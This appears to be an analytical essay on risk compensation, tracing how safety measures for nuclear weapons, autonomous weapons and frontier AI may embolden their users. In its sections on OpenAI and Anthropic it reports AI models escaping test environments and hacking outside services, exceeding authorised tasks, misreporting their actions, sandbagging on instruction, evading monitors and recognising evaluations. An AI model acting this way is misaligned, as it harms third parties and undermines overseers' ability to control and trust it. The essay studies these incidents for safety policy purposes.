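A lock does little to stop a warhead from exploding in a fire or a plane crash. With many early bombs, crews could guard against that danger by keeping the removable nuclear core apart from the explosives until they needed the weapon. Sealed-pit weapons, which arrived in the late 1950s, had the core permanently inside. They were quicker to use but lacked the protection of separate storage, so designers tried to make them "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosives would produce almost no nuclear explosion.

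One-point safety thus helped the military store and fly complete weapons, which comes closer to Peltzman's pattern than anything in the history of PALs. But the designers worked on safety because the military wanted weapons that were ready at short notice. Nobody can observe whether, without one-point safety, the military would have kept the cores separate or accepted a more dangerous sealed weapon.

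The United States never resumed its routine flights of nuclear-armed bombers, which accidents had helped to end, even after its warheads became safer. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The United States stopped the flights after the second crash. From the late 1970s it introduced warheads with explosives that were much less likely to detonate in a crash, and in 1991 it took its bombers off ground alert as well.

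The bombers stayed on the ground even though safer warheads reduced the risk of accidents, which on its own should have made the flights more attractive. By then, the United States could rely on missiles in silos and submarines, so it gained little from keeping armed bombers in the air. The end of the Cold War reduced the gain further.

### Helping new nuclear states

When more countries acquired nuclear weapons, American officials had to consider whether helping them secure their warheads would lead them to take more risks. A state that fears theft or a rogue commander may keep its warheads in pieces, away from its missiles. If another country helps it with locks, it could become comfortable enough to assemble the warheads and send them to military units. Critics of such help also worry that it rewards countries for building the weapons.

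The reply is that a determined state will deploy its weapons whether or not they are safe. In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) argue that denying materials to such states makes those that go ahead more likely to have unsafe arsenals. The United States can keep denying materials in the hope that a state gives up its weapons, or attack, but Feaver and Niou also consider assistance.

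The two sides disagree mainly about what the state would do without a donor's help. Suppose that warheads in pieces carry a 0.1% yearly risk of unauthorised use, deployed warheads without locks carry 2%, and deployed warheads with locks carry 0.5%, and that the state will certainly deploy once it has locks. Help then raises the risk fivefold if the state would otherwise have kept its warheads in pieces, and cuts it by three quarters if the state would have deployed anyway. On these made-up numbers, help lowers the expected risk if the chance that the state would have deployed anyway is above about 21%.

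Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, is the main real case. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States began a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. Officials told reporters in 2007 that the programme had cost almost $100 million and paid for training and equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. The two governments didn't agree to share PALs. American officials worried about the legal limits on helping another country with its weapons, and Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the warhead. Pakistan says it has developed its own code locks.

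In the years that followed, Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 warheads to about 170, by outside estimates. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres. Short-range missiles have to be near the front to be useful, so they increase the pressure to move warheads out of storage in a crisis. The growth of a larger and more dangerous arsenal after the help arrived could be cited as evidence of risk compensation.

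India makes that reading less convincing, because its arsenal also roughly tripled without any publicly known American help of that kind. Pakistan presented the Nasr missile as an answer to Indian plans for a fast, limited invasion, which gave it a reason to build such a missile however well its arsenal was guarded. The United States also withheld PALs, the device that critics feared most, so Pakistan's experience provides little evidence of what would have happened if it had supplied them. Pakistan's case mostly tests the effect of better guarding, and the evidence does not show whether that led to risk compensation.

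### Autonomous weapons

States may still be holding back from fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The model by Stafford and colleagues implies that a partial gain in reliability could end this reluctance and raise the overall risk. They cite a warning by Geist and Lohn (2018) that a new military use of AI is most dangerous just after it becomes possible, before its users have learned how it fails. A government that would have waited out this period might deploy the weapons early after a run of good tests.

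It is much less clear whether governments are waiting for that reason. The American Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, don't ban them but call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic testing and, for many new systems, approval by senior officials. Such rules make some response to better reliability almost automatic, because whether a system can go into service depends on whether it passes its tests. That response is compensation only if the approved weapons replace safer ways of fighting, since approving a weapon that replaces a less reliable one lowers risk.

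States have used weapons with considerable autonomy for decades. Warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, and some loitering munitions search for enemy radars and attack them without further orders. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target on their own during the last part of the flight, usually after a human operator has picked the target. A major reason is radio jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its operator. A drone that needs the link may then miss, so autonomy is valuable even if it still makes mistakes.

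This pattern fits a response to rivalry better than one to safety. It doesn't rule out compensation, since armies would presumably use fewer of these drones if they often attacked their own side. Better target recognition also makes a drone both safer and more effective, and no public record separates the two effects. To identify compensation, a researcher would need a case where a government relaxed its limits after its weapons became more reliable, while the threat it faced stayed about the same. Such cases are hard to find because of secrecy and because the threat rarely stays the same.

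Reliability tests could also reassure governments about a danger the tests don't measure. Stafford and colleagues mention a possible "flash war", in which opposing sides' automated systems react to each other in unexpected ways, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden stock market crashes. A drone that nearly always identifies its target correctly could still take part in such an escalation. If good test results led both sides to field many more of these weapons, the risk of an unintended war could rise even as accidents per weapon fell.

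In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI models for fully autonomous weapons because, it said, the models were not yet reliable enough. It offered to work with the military on making them more reliable. The Defense Department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, so the restraint came from the company rather than the state. Better reliability would weaken Anthropic's stated objection, but the department was already asking to use the models without that restriction.

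## The record of AI developers

Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons limited what a customer could do with its models. Developers can also hold back their own research and releases, and a safety technique can weaken that restraint only where developers are already exercising it. In 2024, Trammell thought they were showing little restraint. By late 2026, OpenAI had paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release, and after each delay it went ahead with stronger safeguards. This looks like risk compensation, but whether it is depends on what OpenAI would have done without the safeguards.

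### The dispute over human feedback

An earlier dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of Trammell's examples of safety work. Paul Christiano worked on it as safety research from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), published eight weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he replied to people who thought the research had done more harm than good. He still stood behind the work, but he didn't think research on RLHF was automatically beneficial, and he wanted alignment research to address real alignment problems.

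The argument depended on how much the method was worth to companies. Christiano thought it mattered little to their profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. One commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release, because the commenter thought ChatGPT differed from the older GPT-3 in little except human feedback. ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter guessed that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

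That guess probably gives the method too much credit. OpenAI made models trained with human feedback the default for outside developers in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and no arms race followed. ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model and a free public chat window. Another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that the team behind ChatGPT would have used this method, or something equally good, anyway. If the chance of that was 80%, the earlier research's expected effect falls from $10 billion to $2 billion.

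Even the full $10 billion would mostly not be risk compensation, because fear of a disaster hadn't been keeping a popular chatbot off the market. Human feedback gave companies a better product, which in Gan's terms made the prize larger. Google comes closer to a case of restraint. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but gave the public only limited access, partly out of concern for its reputation. In March 2023 it released a chatbot based on LaMDA, a change that ChatGPT's success explains better than any new safety technique does.

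### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Critical is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework required the company to slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

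The table lists what OpenAI held back between July and November.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What it did before going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Isolated its research systems better and monitored more of them |
| Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Set new safety and security requirements |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Until September 3 | Strengthened refusals and monitoring, and limited access to cyber functions |
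| Training of its most advanced models | September 20 to October 1 | Strengthened containment again |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Never released | Released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on November 17 |

The September pause began after a model used a configuration error to get out of the "offline world", a stored copy of the web with no live connection, in which OpenAI trains its models. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it then had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses in its research systems. The agents found several, including previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences before resuming.

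These delays are good evidence of restraint because they set back OpenAI's own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring, one part of the safety tax, uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the model activity being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. A lab that had a fixed supply of computing power for running its models and monitored all their activity would get about 17% less work done. Cutting the overhead to 10% would reduce that loss to about 9%, so a rival would gain less by skipping the monitoring, as with a lower t in Armstrong's race.

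The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Fortune reports that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during the hold on its largest run. In Gan's main scenario, even an extra month of delay across the whole industry lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly. The pauses ended when OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough, so their short length doesn't show that its restraint was weak. If it had failed to develop those safeguards, OpenAI might have waited for months, or pressure from rivals might have ended the pauses just as soon.

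OpenAI may also have been protecting itself from ordinary business losses, like the firm in Choi's model. A company whose agents hack other companies can expect lawsuits, angry customers and closer government scrutiny. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to separate from ordinary quality control. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks users had authorised and didn't always disclose accurately what it had done. Few businesses would want such a model, even if it were safe for everyone else. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and that the model had fallen short of the company's standard.

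A company's motive for holding back affects which safeguards will make it bolder. A company that mainly fears embarrassing incidents will speed up in response to a technique that prevents them, but hardly at all in response to one that only makes a remote catastrophe less likely. A technique that stopped the visible incidents but did nothing about the remote catastrophe could therefore remove the company's only reason to hold back.

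### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic said in an August 31 post that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that same summer. These environments are simulated tasks in which its models learn by trial and error.

Six months earlier, Anthropic had weakened its formal commitment to pause. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, the company had pledged to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

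This is a milder version of Armstrong's race, in which a team with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic gave up only its commitment to pause. But the new policy makes restraint depend on Anthropic's lead, which a safety technique can change. If Anthropic shared a technique that helped a rival release a more capable model and catch up, Anthropic's lead would shrink and its commitment to pause would weaken.

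The weaker pledge would also make the offset smaller. A company that wouldn't hold back in a close race has less restraint to lose, so a safety technique would keep more of its direct benefit. But the company would be taking more risk to begin with, so this isn't an argument for weakening the pledge. Bitter enemies in Stafford's model show the same pattern.

Anthropic's August pause doesn't test the policy. It covered only some training environments, and because OpenAI was slowing down at around the same time, Anthropic risked less of its position than it would have with its main rival at full speed. A real test would be a long pause that set the developer back while a rival pressed ahead. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the voluntary White House Accord would require such a pause.

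### What OpenAI released with its new safeguards

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Two days later, it opened the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

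Under OpenAI's rules, better safeguards lead to the release of more capable systems almost by design. OpenAI can release a model at the Critical level only once the safeguards are good enough. Risk rises if the added danger outweighs the protection the safeguards provide.

In OpenAI's published tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, and Astra refused 91.5%. Because the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a successful request to Astra could do almost five times as much damage before the expected damage per attempt was higher than with Sol. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 99% of the time with Sol and 59% of the time with Astra, so a success with Astra could do only 1.7 times as much damage before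 the expected damage was higher. Real attempts aren't independent, partly because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems on their own initiative. It gave them the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind the Hugging Face incident and left open a tempting way to cheat. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into the off-limits systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. By this measure, the more capable model was also much safer. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when researchers instructed it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. Monitoring is one of the safeguards that justified the release, so part of that protection weakens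 as the models improve.

Restricting an AI model's functions resembles partial deployment in Stafford's model, except that a company that blocks certain requests still runs the full AI model, and a successful jailbreak may expose the blocked capabilities. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, so their risks can differ only as long as the safeguards work.

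The restrictions can also inconvenience ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that wanted to turn every safety gain into performance would try to avoid such interruptions, so OpenAI's acceptance of them suggests that it kept part of the gain as safety.

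### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited roughly two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model. The next day, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow its releases but "give us greater confidence to safely move forward". That statement is consistent with either restraint or risk compensation.

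GPT-6.2 is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. In an OpenAI test based on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with Astra's 31.5%, according to the news site Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). If the same share of jailbreaks succeeded, an attacker would get about 70% more working exploits per attempt. To prevent any increase, OpenAI would have had to cut that share from 8.5% in September to about 5%.

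In early tests, GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI responded by making the model refuse a wider range of high-risk requests. As a result, although GPT-6.2 was better at hacking, most customers got less help from it than from GPT-6 Astra, even with permitted cybersecurity work. In this area OpenAI gave up performance to keep risk down, which is the opposite of risk compensation. Knowing whether it gave up enough would require measuring what determined attackers can get from the model.

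OpenAI's treatment of honesty suggests the opposite. It shelved GPT-6.1 partly because the model didn't report its own actions accurately. GPT-6.2 also fails to mention obstacles it met during a task more often than GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". thezvi's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the new models.

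GPT-6.2 may have been much more honest than GPT-6.1, though not quite as honest as GPT-6 Astra. Or OpenAI may have accepted behaviour it would have rejected in September because it now trusted its other safeguards to catch the consequences, which would be risk compensation. Comparing the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same honesty tests would help distinguish these explanations, and this is the closest the public record comes to a test of risk compensation by an AI developer.

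Safeguards may also have sped up research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High level for AI self-improvement, its measure of how much a model can contribute to building better AI. Infobae reports that before using the model more widely inside the company, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept the model away from its research, Control Room made AI development faster, which would be the kind of compensation Gan's model describes. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of any speedup.

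Rivalry could explain the November release even if the safeguards played no part. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI advertised a better score than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The timing may be a coincidence, but OpenAI had strong reasons to release something.

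### The missing counterfactual

Risk compensation predicts that companies will release models after adding new safeguards, but a company might also have released the model anyway, with the safeguard only making it less dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that Astra carries a 0.5% risk of severe harm each month without the new safeguards and 0.1% with them. If OpenAI would have released it in September regardless, the safeguards removed 1.2 percentage points of risk by December. If OpenAI would have waited until December for the same safeguards, having them in September added 0.3 points, because the model was in use for three more months. Whether the safeguards raised or lowered risk depends on what OpenAI would have done without them, which it never had to decide.

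OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after scheduling its release, which is some evidence that it would also have held Astra back until it had better safeguards. But Anthropic's policy change shows that a lab can revise its rules when they become burdensome. OpenAI might have done the same if the safeguards had taken a year and a rival had released an equally capable model in the meantime.

Gains in capability also lead to gains in safety. In August 2026, OpenAI's framework required better safety after a more capable model had been developed. Capable models also help with safety work. OpenAI used other models to help supervise Astra's training, according to Axios, and its agents found the weaknesses that it fixed in September. In *Pacing model development*, OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Safety and capability would therefore tend to rise together even if no developer used a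 safety gain to take more risk.

The safeguards may also be weaker than they look, which would make going faster in response to them more dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI's tests also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If models behave better when they notice a test, their scores will overstate how safe they are. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores from one model to the next are therefore a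 sign of losing ground. That may be too strong, since noticing a test doesn't always change how a model behaves, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

Anthropic's own assessments raise a similar difficulty. The company rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models as "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September, while it was also working on its safeguards. This doesn't establish an offset above 1, because the ratings have no published probabilities and two ratings don't make a trend. The rating could have risen because the models became more capable, because the company learned something from the summer's incidents about models it already had, or because its assessors became stricter. Most importantly, the ratings don't show what the risk would have been without the safeguards, which worked if the risk would otherwise have risen further.

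### Measuring an offset for AI

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the offset for AI. To produce one, researchers would need to measure a safeguard's direct effect, the developer's response to it, and the risk that response adds.

The direct effect of a safeguard is the easiest to study, because a developer can test the same model with and without it. Comparing Sol and Astra is less useful, because the two models also differ in capability and training. Even a test on a single model would measure protection only against the attacks and failures that the testers thought of.

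To measure risk compensation, researchers would need to know what a developer would have done without the safer technique. Road researchers could compare American states that passed seat-belt laws in different years, but there are only a few leading AI labs, they learn of one another's techniques quickly, and each new model changes many things at once. Labs' internal records might provide better evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Such documents could show which plans a lab had rejected as too dangerous and whether it revived them once a new safeguard became available. However, a lab might describe its earlier plans in whatever way made the safeguard look best.

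The added risk is the hardest to estimate, since no AI catastrophe has occurred. Smaller incidents could be counted instead. The Straits Times reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But OpenAI found these cases in a broad review it began after the Hugging Face incident, and a lab that looks harder will find more. Better monitoring could therefore raise the number of recorded incidents while lowering the number that happened, and an offset calculated from those records would be too high.

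## Proposals for keeping a safety gain

Funders and governments have to decide which safety work to support before anyone has measured an offset for AI. Most of the advice they have comes from formal models, and some of it conflicts.

### Choosing research that is hard to convert

Trammell advises safety researchers to focus on systems that a developer would deploy anyway, without also making it much safer to deploy the more ambitious systems that the developer is holding back. He also favours techniques that work better than developers think, and fields where developers need a long time to turn a technique into extra capability, because everyone is safer in the meantime. He acknowledges that companies may respond to outside help by doing less themselves, since they may already be putting a lot of work into systems they are about to release.

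In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn that a technique that works on existing AI but fails on stronger systems can also create a false sense of security. They discuss Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that misbehaved openly. Microsoft could apparently have prevented much of this with human feedback. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because Sydney alerted people to the problem without causing much harm.

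In the safety-performance tradeoff model, such a misunderstanding could greatly reduce safety. The technique that stops working above a performance of 40 raised safety from 67% to 80% when both firms knew its limit. If they wrongly believe it works at every level, both choose a performance of 67, where it gives no protection, and safety falls to 33%. Guest and colleagues therefore want researchers to state whether they expect a technique to work on more capable systems. They also want developers to keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a system after release, for example by offering it only through an online interface.

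Research that measures risk, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, helps most when developers are overconfident, though they may see little need for it. In Trammell's model with k = 1 and a true S of 2, accurate tests would raise the chance of survival from 22% to 61% if a company had thought S was 4. They would lower it from 100% to 61% if the company had thought S was 1, because it would otherwise not have deployed.

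### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for a range of safety levels in which deploying a system is worth the risk to its developer but not to society. Even a selfish developer won't deploy a system below this range, and deploying one above it benefits everyone. The valley exists because a disaster would also harm people who have no share in the developer's profits.

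Suppose a developer gains 1 from a safe deployment and loses 4 in a disaster, while the world gains 2 and loses 198. The developer will deploy if the risk is below 20%, but the world benefits only if it is below 1%. A technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 15% leads the developer to deploy, so the actual risk rises from zero to 15%. A second technique that cuts it to 5% then makes the world safer, although the risk is still above 1%. Partial progress is therefore worse than none only when it leads a developer to deploy, and any improvement helps if the developer would have deployed anyway.

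Guest and colleagues add that a developer can face the same problem when it decides whether to start or continue training, and that it may enter the valley by misjudging the risk. They suggest that governments license risky systems, because a regulator gains less from a deployment than the company does. They also suggest a windfall clause, under which developers give up part of any extremely large profits. In the example, a clause that took three quarters of the gain would lower the highest risk the developer accepts from 20% to about 6%. It would have no effect if the system's profits never reached the clause's threshold.

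Other remedies would reduce the number of developers that could push society into the valley. Governments could restrict access to very large computing clusters, and companies could protect their models against theft. Guest and colleagues warn that restricting access to computing may concentrate power in a few hands. They still call alignment work "extremely valuable", but they list the dangerous valley third among four ways it can backfire, ordered roughly by how much harm they expect.

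### Arguments that safety research does harm

A 2022 argument on an AI safety forum is more pessimistic. No company could sell a household robot that occasionally killed babies, so even weak systems need some safety work before companies can profit from them. If AI systems behave well until they suddenly become dangerous, this work helps companies reach the dangerous stage but doesn't protect anyone after that.

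How much harm this does depends on how close researchers are to solving the problem. Suppose a research programme raises the chance that a company deploys an advanced system from 50% to 60%. If the programme also raises the chance that the system is safe from 5% to 6%, the chance of catastrophe rises from about 48% to 56%. If it instead raises the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 60%, the chance of catastrophe falls slightly, from 25% to 24%. The argument is weaker if failures are gradual, because even imperfect safety work then reduces the damage.

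The value of outside help also depends on whether companies would do the work anyway. They already have reasons to stop chatbots from making racist remarks, so outside help with that problem changes little. Abstract research that every developer could use, but none could easily profit from, is less likely to get done without outside support. The person who made the 2022 argument still favoured continuing safety research, because it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one.

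According to a 2026 forum argument, safety research can put cautious labs at a disadvantage even without risk compensation. If researchers show that AI needs more safeguards but no law requires them, only cautious labs will adopt them and slow down. Reckless labs will then attract more investment and use their better models to improve faster, until one of them leads the race. The proposed remedy is to spend more on policy work, if necessary by taking money from research.

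This argument applies mainly to research that finds a need for more safeguards, which makes caution more burdensome. Research that makes existing safeguards less burdensome has the opposite effect, like a lower t in Armstrong's race. The argument's proponent thought its weakest premise was perhaps that caution slows labs down, but OpenAI's account of its costly delays supports that premise. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead, which suggests that a cautious lab could instead keep up by becoming less cautious. A rule that bound every lab would help in both cases.

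### Holding back small advances

If a small safety advance could tempt rivals to give up their restraint, researchers might keep such advances secret until they add up to a large one. In the model of rival states by Stafford and colleagues, this would sometimes work. For example, two tied states with an enmity of 0.3 hold back because full deployment carries a 25% risk of disaster, and the overall risk is 9%. If researchers release a technique that cuts the risk of full deployment to 15%, both states deploy fully, and the overall risk rises to 16%. If the researchers wait until they can cut the risk of full deployment to 6%, the overall risk falls to about 6%.

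But if neither state trusts the other and both are already deploying fully, the first technique would cut the overall risk from 26% to 16%. Withholding it could mean that people die in a disaster that researchers knew how to prevent. On these numbers, releasing the technique lowers the expected risk unless there is more than about a 60% chance that the states are holding back. Outsiders would rarely have the evidence to be that confident.

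Researchers also can't be sure that the larger advance will ever come, or that nobody else will discover and publish the smaller one. Guest and colleagues consider a related problem, alignment findings that could also speed up work on capabilities. They suggest sharing some of these only with groups that work on reducing risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. They add that this will often be inappropriate, because secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to check a finding and build on it.

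### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leading state could instead offer its knowledge to a rival in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a pact and compares it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, countries that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them and helps them run their nuclear facilities safely.

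In the model, two states research AI. Their research produces useful advances and may eventually produce a transformative AI, which ends the race. It can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes an advance, it gives the laggard an older one that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both race from then on. The laggard can't use what it receives to take more risk unless it breaks the pact and loses access to further advances.

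Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge works. As the leader pulls further ahead, the laggard's threat to start racing weakens, so the leader has less reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

The pact often works only if the gap between the states is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader must be exactly two advances ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. The stakes must also be high in this example, because the leader won't share at any gap if losing the race is only a quarter as bad.

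A safety technique can undermine such a pact. The paper doesn't examine this case, but the result follows from the model's equations when the leader is very far ahead and the laggard would race without a deal. The leader then keeps sharing only if the harm it expects from the laggard's accidents in each period is at least half of what one advance is worth per period. Suppose that an advance is worth 0.9 per period and that accidents from each state's research are expected to do 0.5 of harm to both states. The leader shares because 0.5 is more than half of 0.9, and only its own research causes accidents. If a technique cuts the harm from each state's research to 0.4, the leader stops sharing and both states do research. The total expected harm to each state then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 per period. To reduce that total, the technique would have to cut the harm from each state's research below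 0.25.

The nuclear treaty's record gives the idea some support. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, although alliances also explain part of this. The first American and Soviet draft offered other countries little in return for giving up the weapons. Those countries objected, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The two powers then added guarantees on civilian technology. However, some research has found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek and eventually acquire weapons. This problem could be worse with AI, because building a useful system may take much the same knowledge as building a dangerous one.

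Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader in some cases. In their model, when the loser of a race can also cause a disaster, each state has less reason to be careful because part of the risk depends on its rival. If enmity is 0.9 and no state knows anyone's capability, including its own, each state that wasn't already fully safe chooses 45% less safety when both states' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count. The suggestion is tentative because the model doesn't include techniques that make safety easier to achieve.

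### Letting rivals see each other's capabilities

Knowing each other's capabilities may make rivals more careful or less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues study this by changing Armstrong's race so that a lead improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. They call a race more decisive when a given lead improves that chance by more. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does, up to the point where a lead equal to a tenth of the performance a state would lose by being fully safe gives it about a 65% chance of winning. In more decisive races, private knowledge is safer.

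Public knowledge lets a state that is far ahead be more cautious, and it discourages a state that is far behind from racing. In a highly decisive race, corner-cutting by close rivals outweighs these benefits.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build more of its own. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public figures might have slowed this race. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to speed up a satellite programme that was only months behind. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them as illustrations. Soviet leaders had also boasted about their missiles, so the missile case is as much about deception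 as secrecy.

Fudenberg and Koh's model supports openness more strongly, because its firms can hold back only if they find out soon enough that a rival has started to race. These firms can respond to each other over time, whereas the states in Emery-Xu's model choose their level of safety once. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information may help more when rivals can make agreements. Publishing capabilities is therefore most useful as part of an agreement to hold back, and riskiest when there is no agreement, the rivals are close and a small lead is likely to decide the race.

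### Limits on capability, deployment and speed

Trammell suggests pairing better safety with a cap on capability. In his model with k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers an unrestricted company's chance of survival from 61% to 47%, but a cap keeping C at 1 would raise it to 78%. A cap of 1.5 would allow 50% more capability and still raise the chance of survival to 69%, while a cap of 2 would leave it at 61%. In this model, a cap therefore preserves some of the safety gain as long as it lets C grow by a smaller proportion than S.

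A cap has to cover every way a developer could use the gain. If a law limited only the computing power used for training, a company with a better safety technique could still release its model to more customers or give it more freedom to act. If the law limited only deployment, the company could still use more powerful models in its own research. Regulators would also need to update a limit on computing power, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of it.

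Suppose that a regulator instead licenses any system with at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster. This keeps the most dangerous systems off the market, but a company that halves the risk of its current system can then build a more capable one that brings the risk back to 1%. The added capability cancels the whole safety gain, as in Wilde's theory, except that the law sets the target level of risk. The total risk can rise if safer techniques let more systems qualify. Ten independent systems that each carry a 1% risk have nearly a 10% chance of causing at least one disaster. To keep part of each safety gain, the regulator would have to lower the limit as techniques improved and set another limit on the total risk from all systems.

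Limits on speed, such as the common rule in Gan's model, also give researchers more time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing would make technical safety research less likely to succeed. It also gives the opposing argument that safety research depends on progress at the frontier, because results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones and more capable AI can do some of the safety research itself. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

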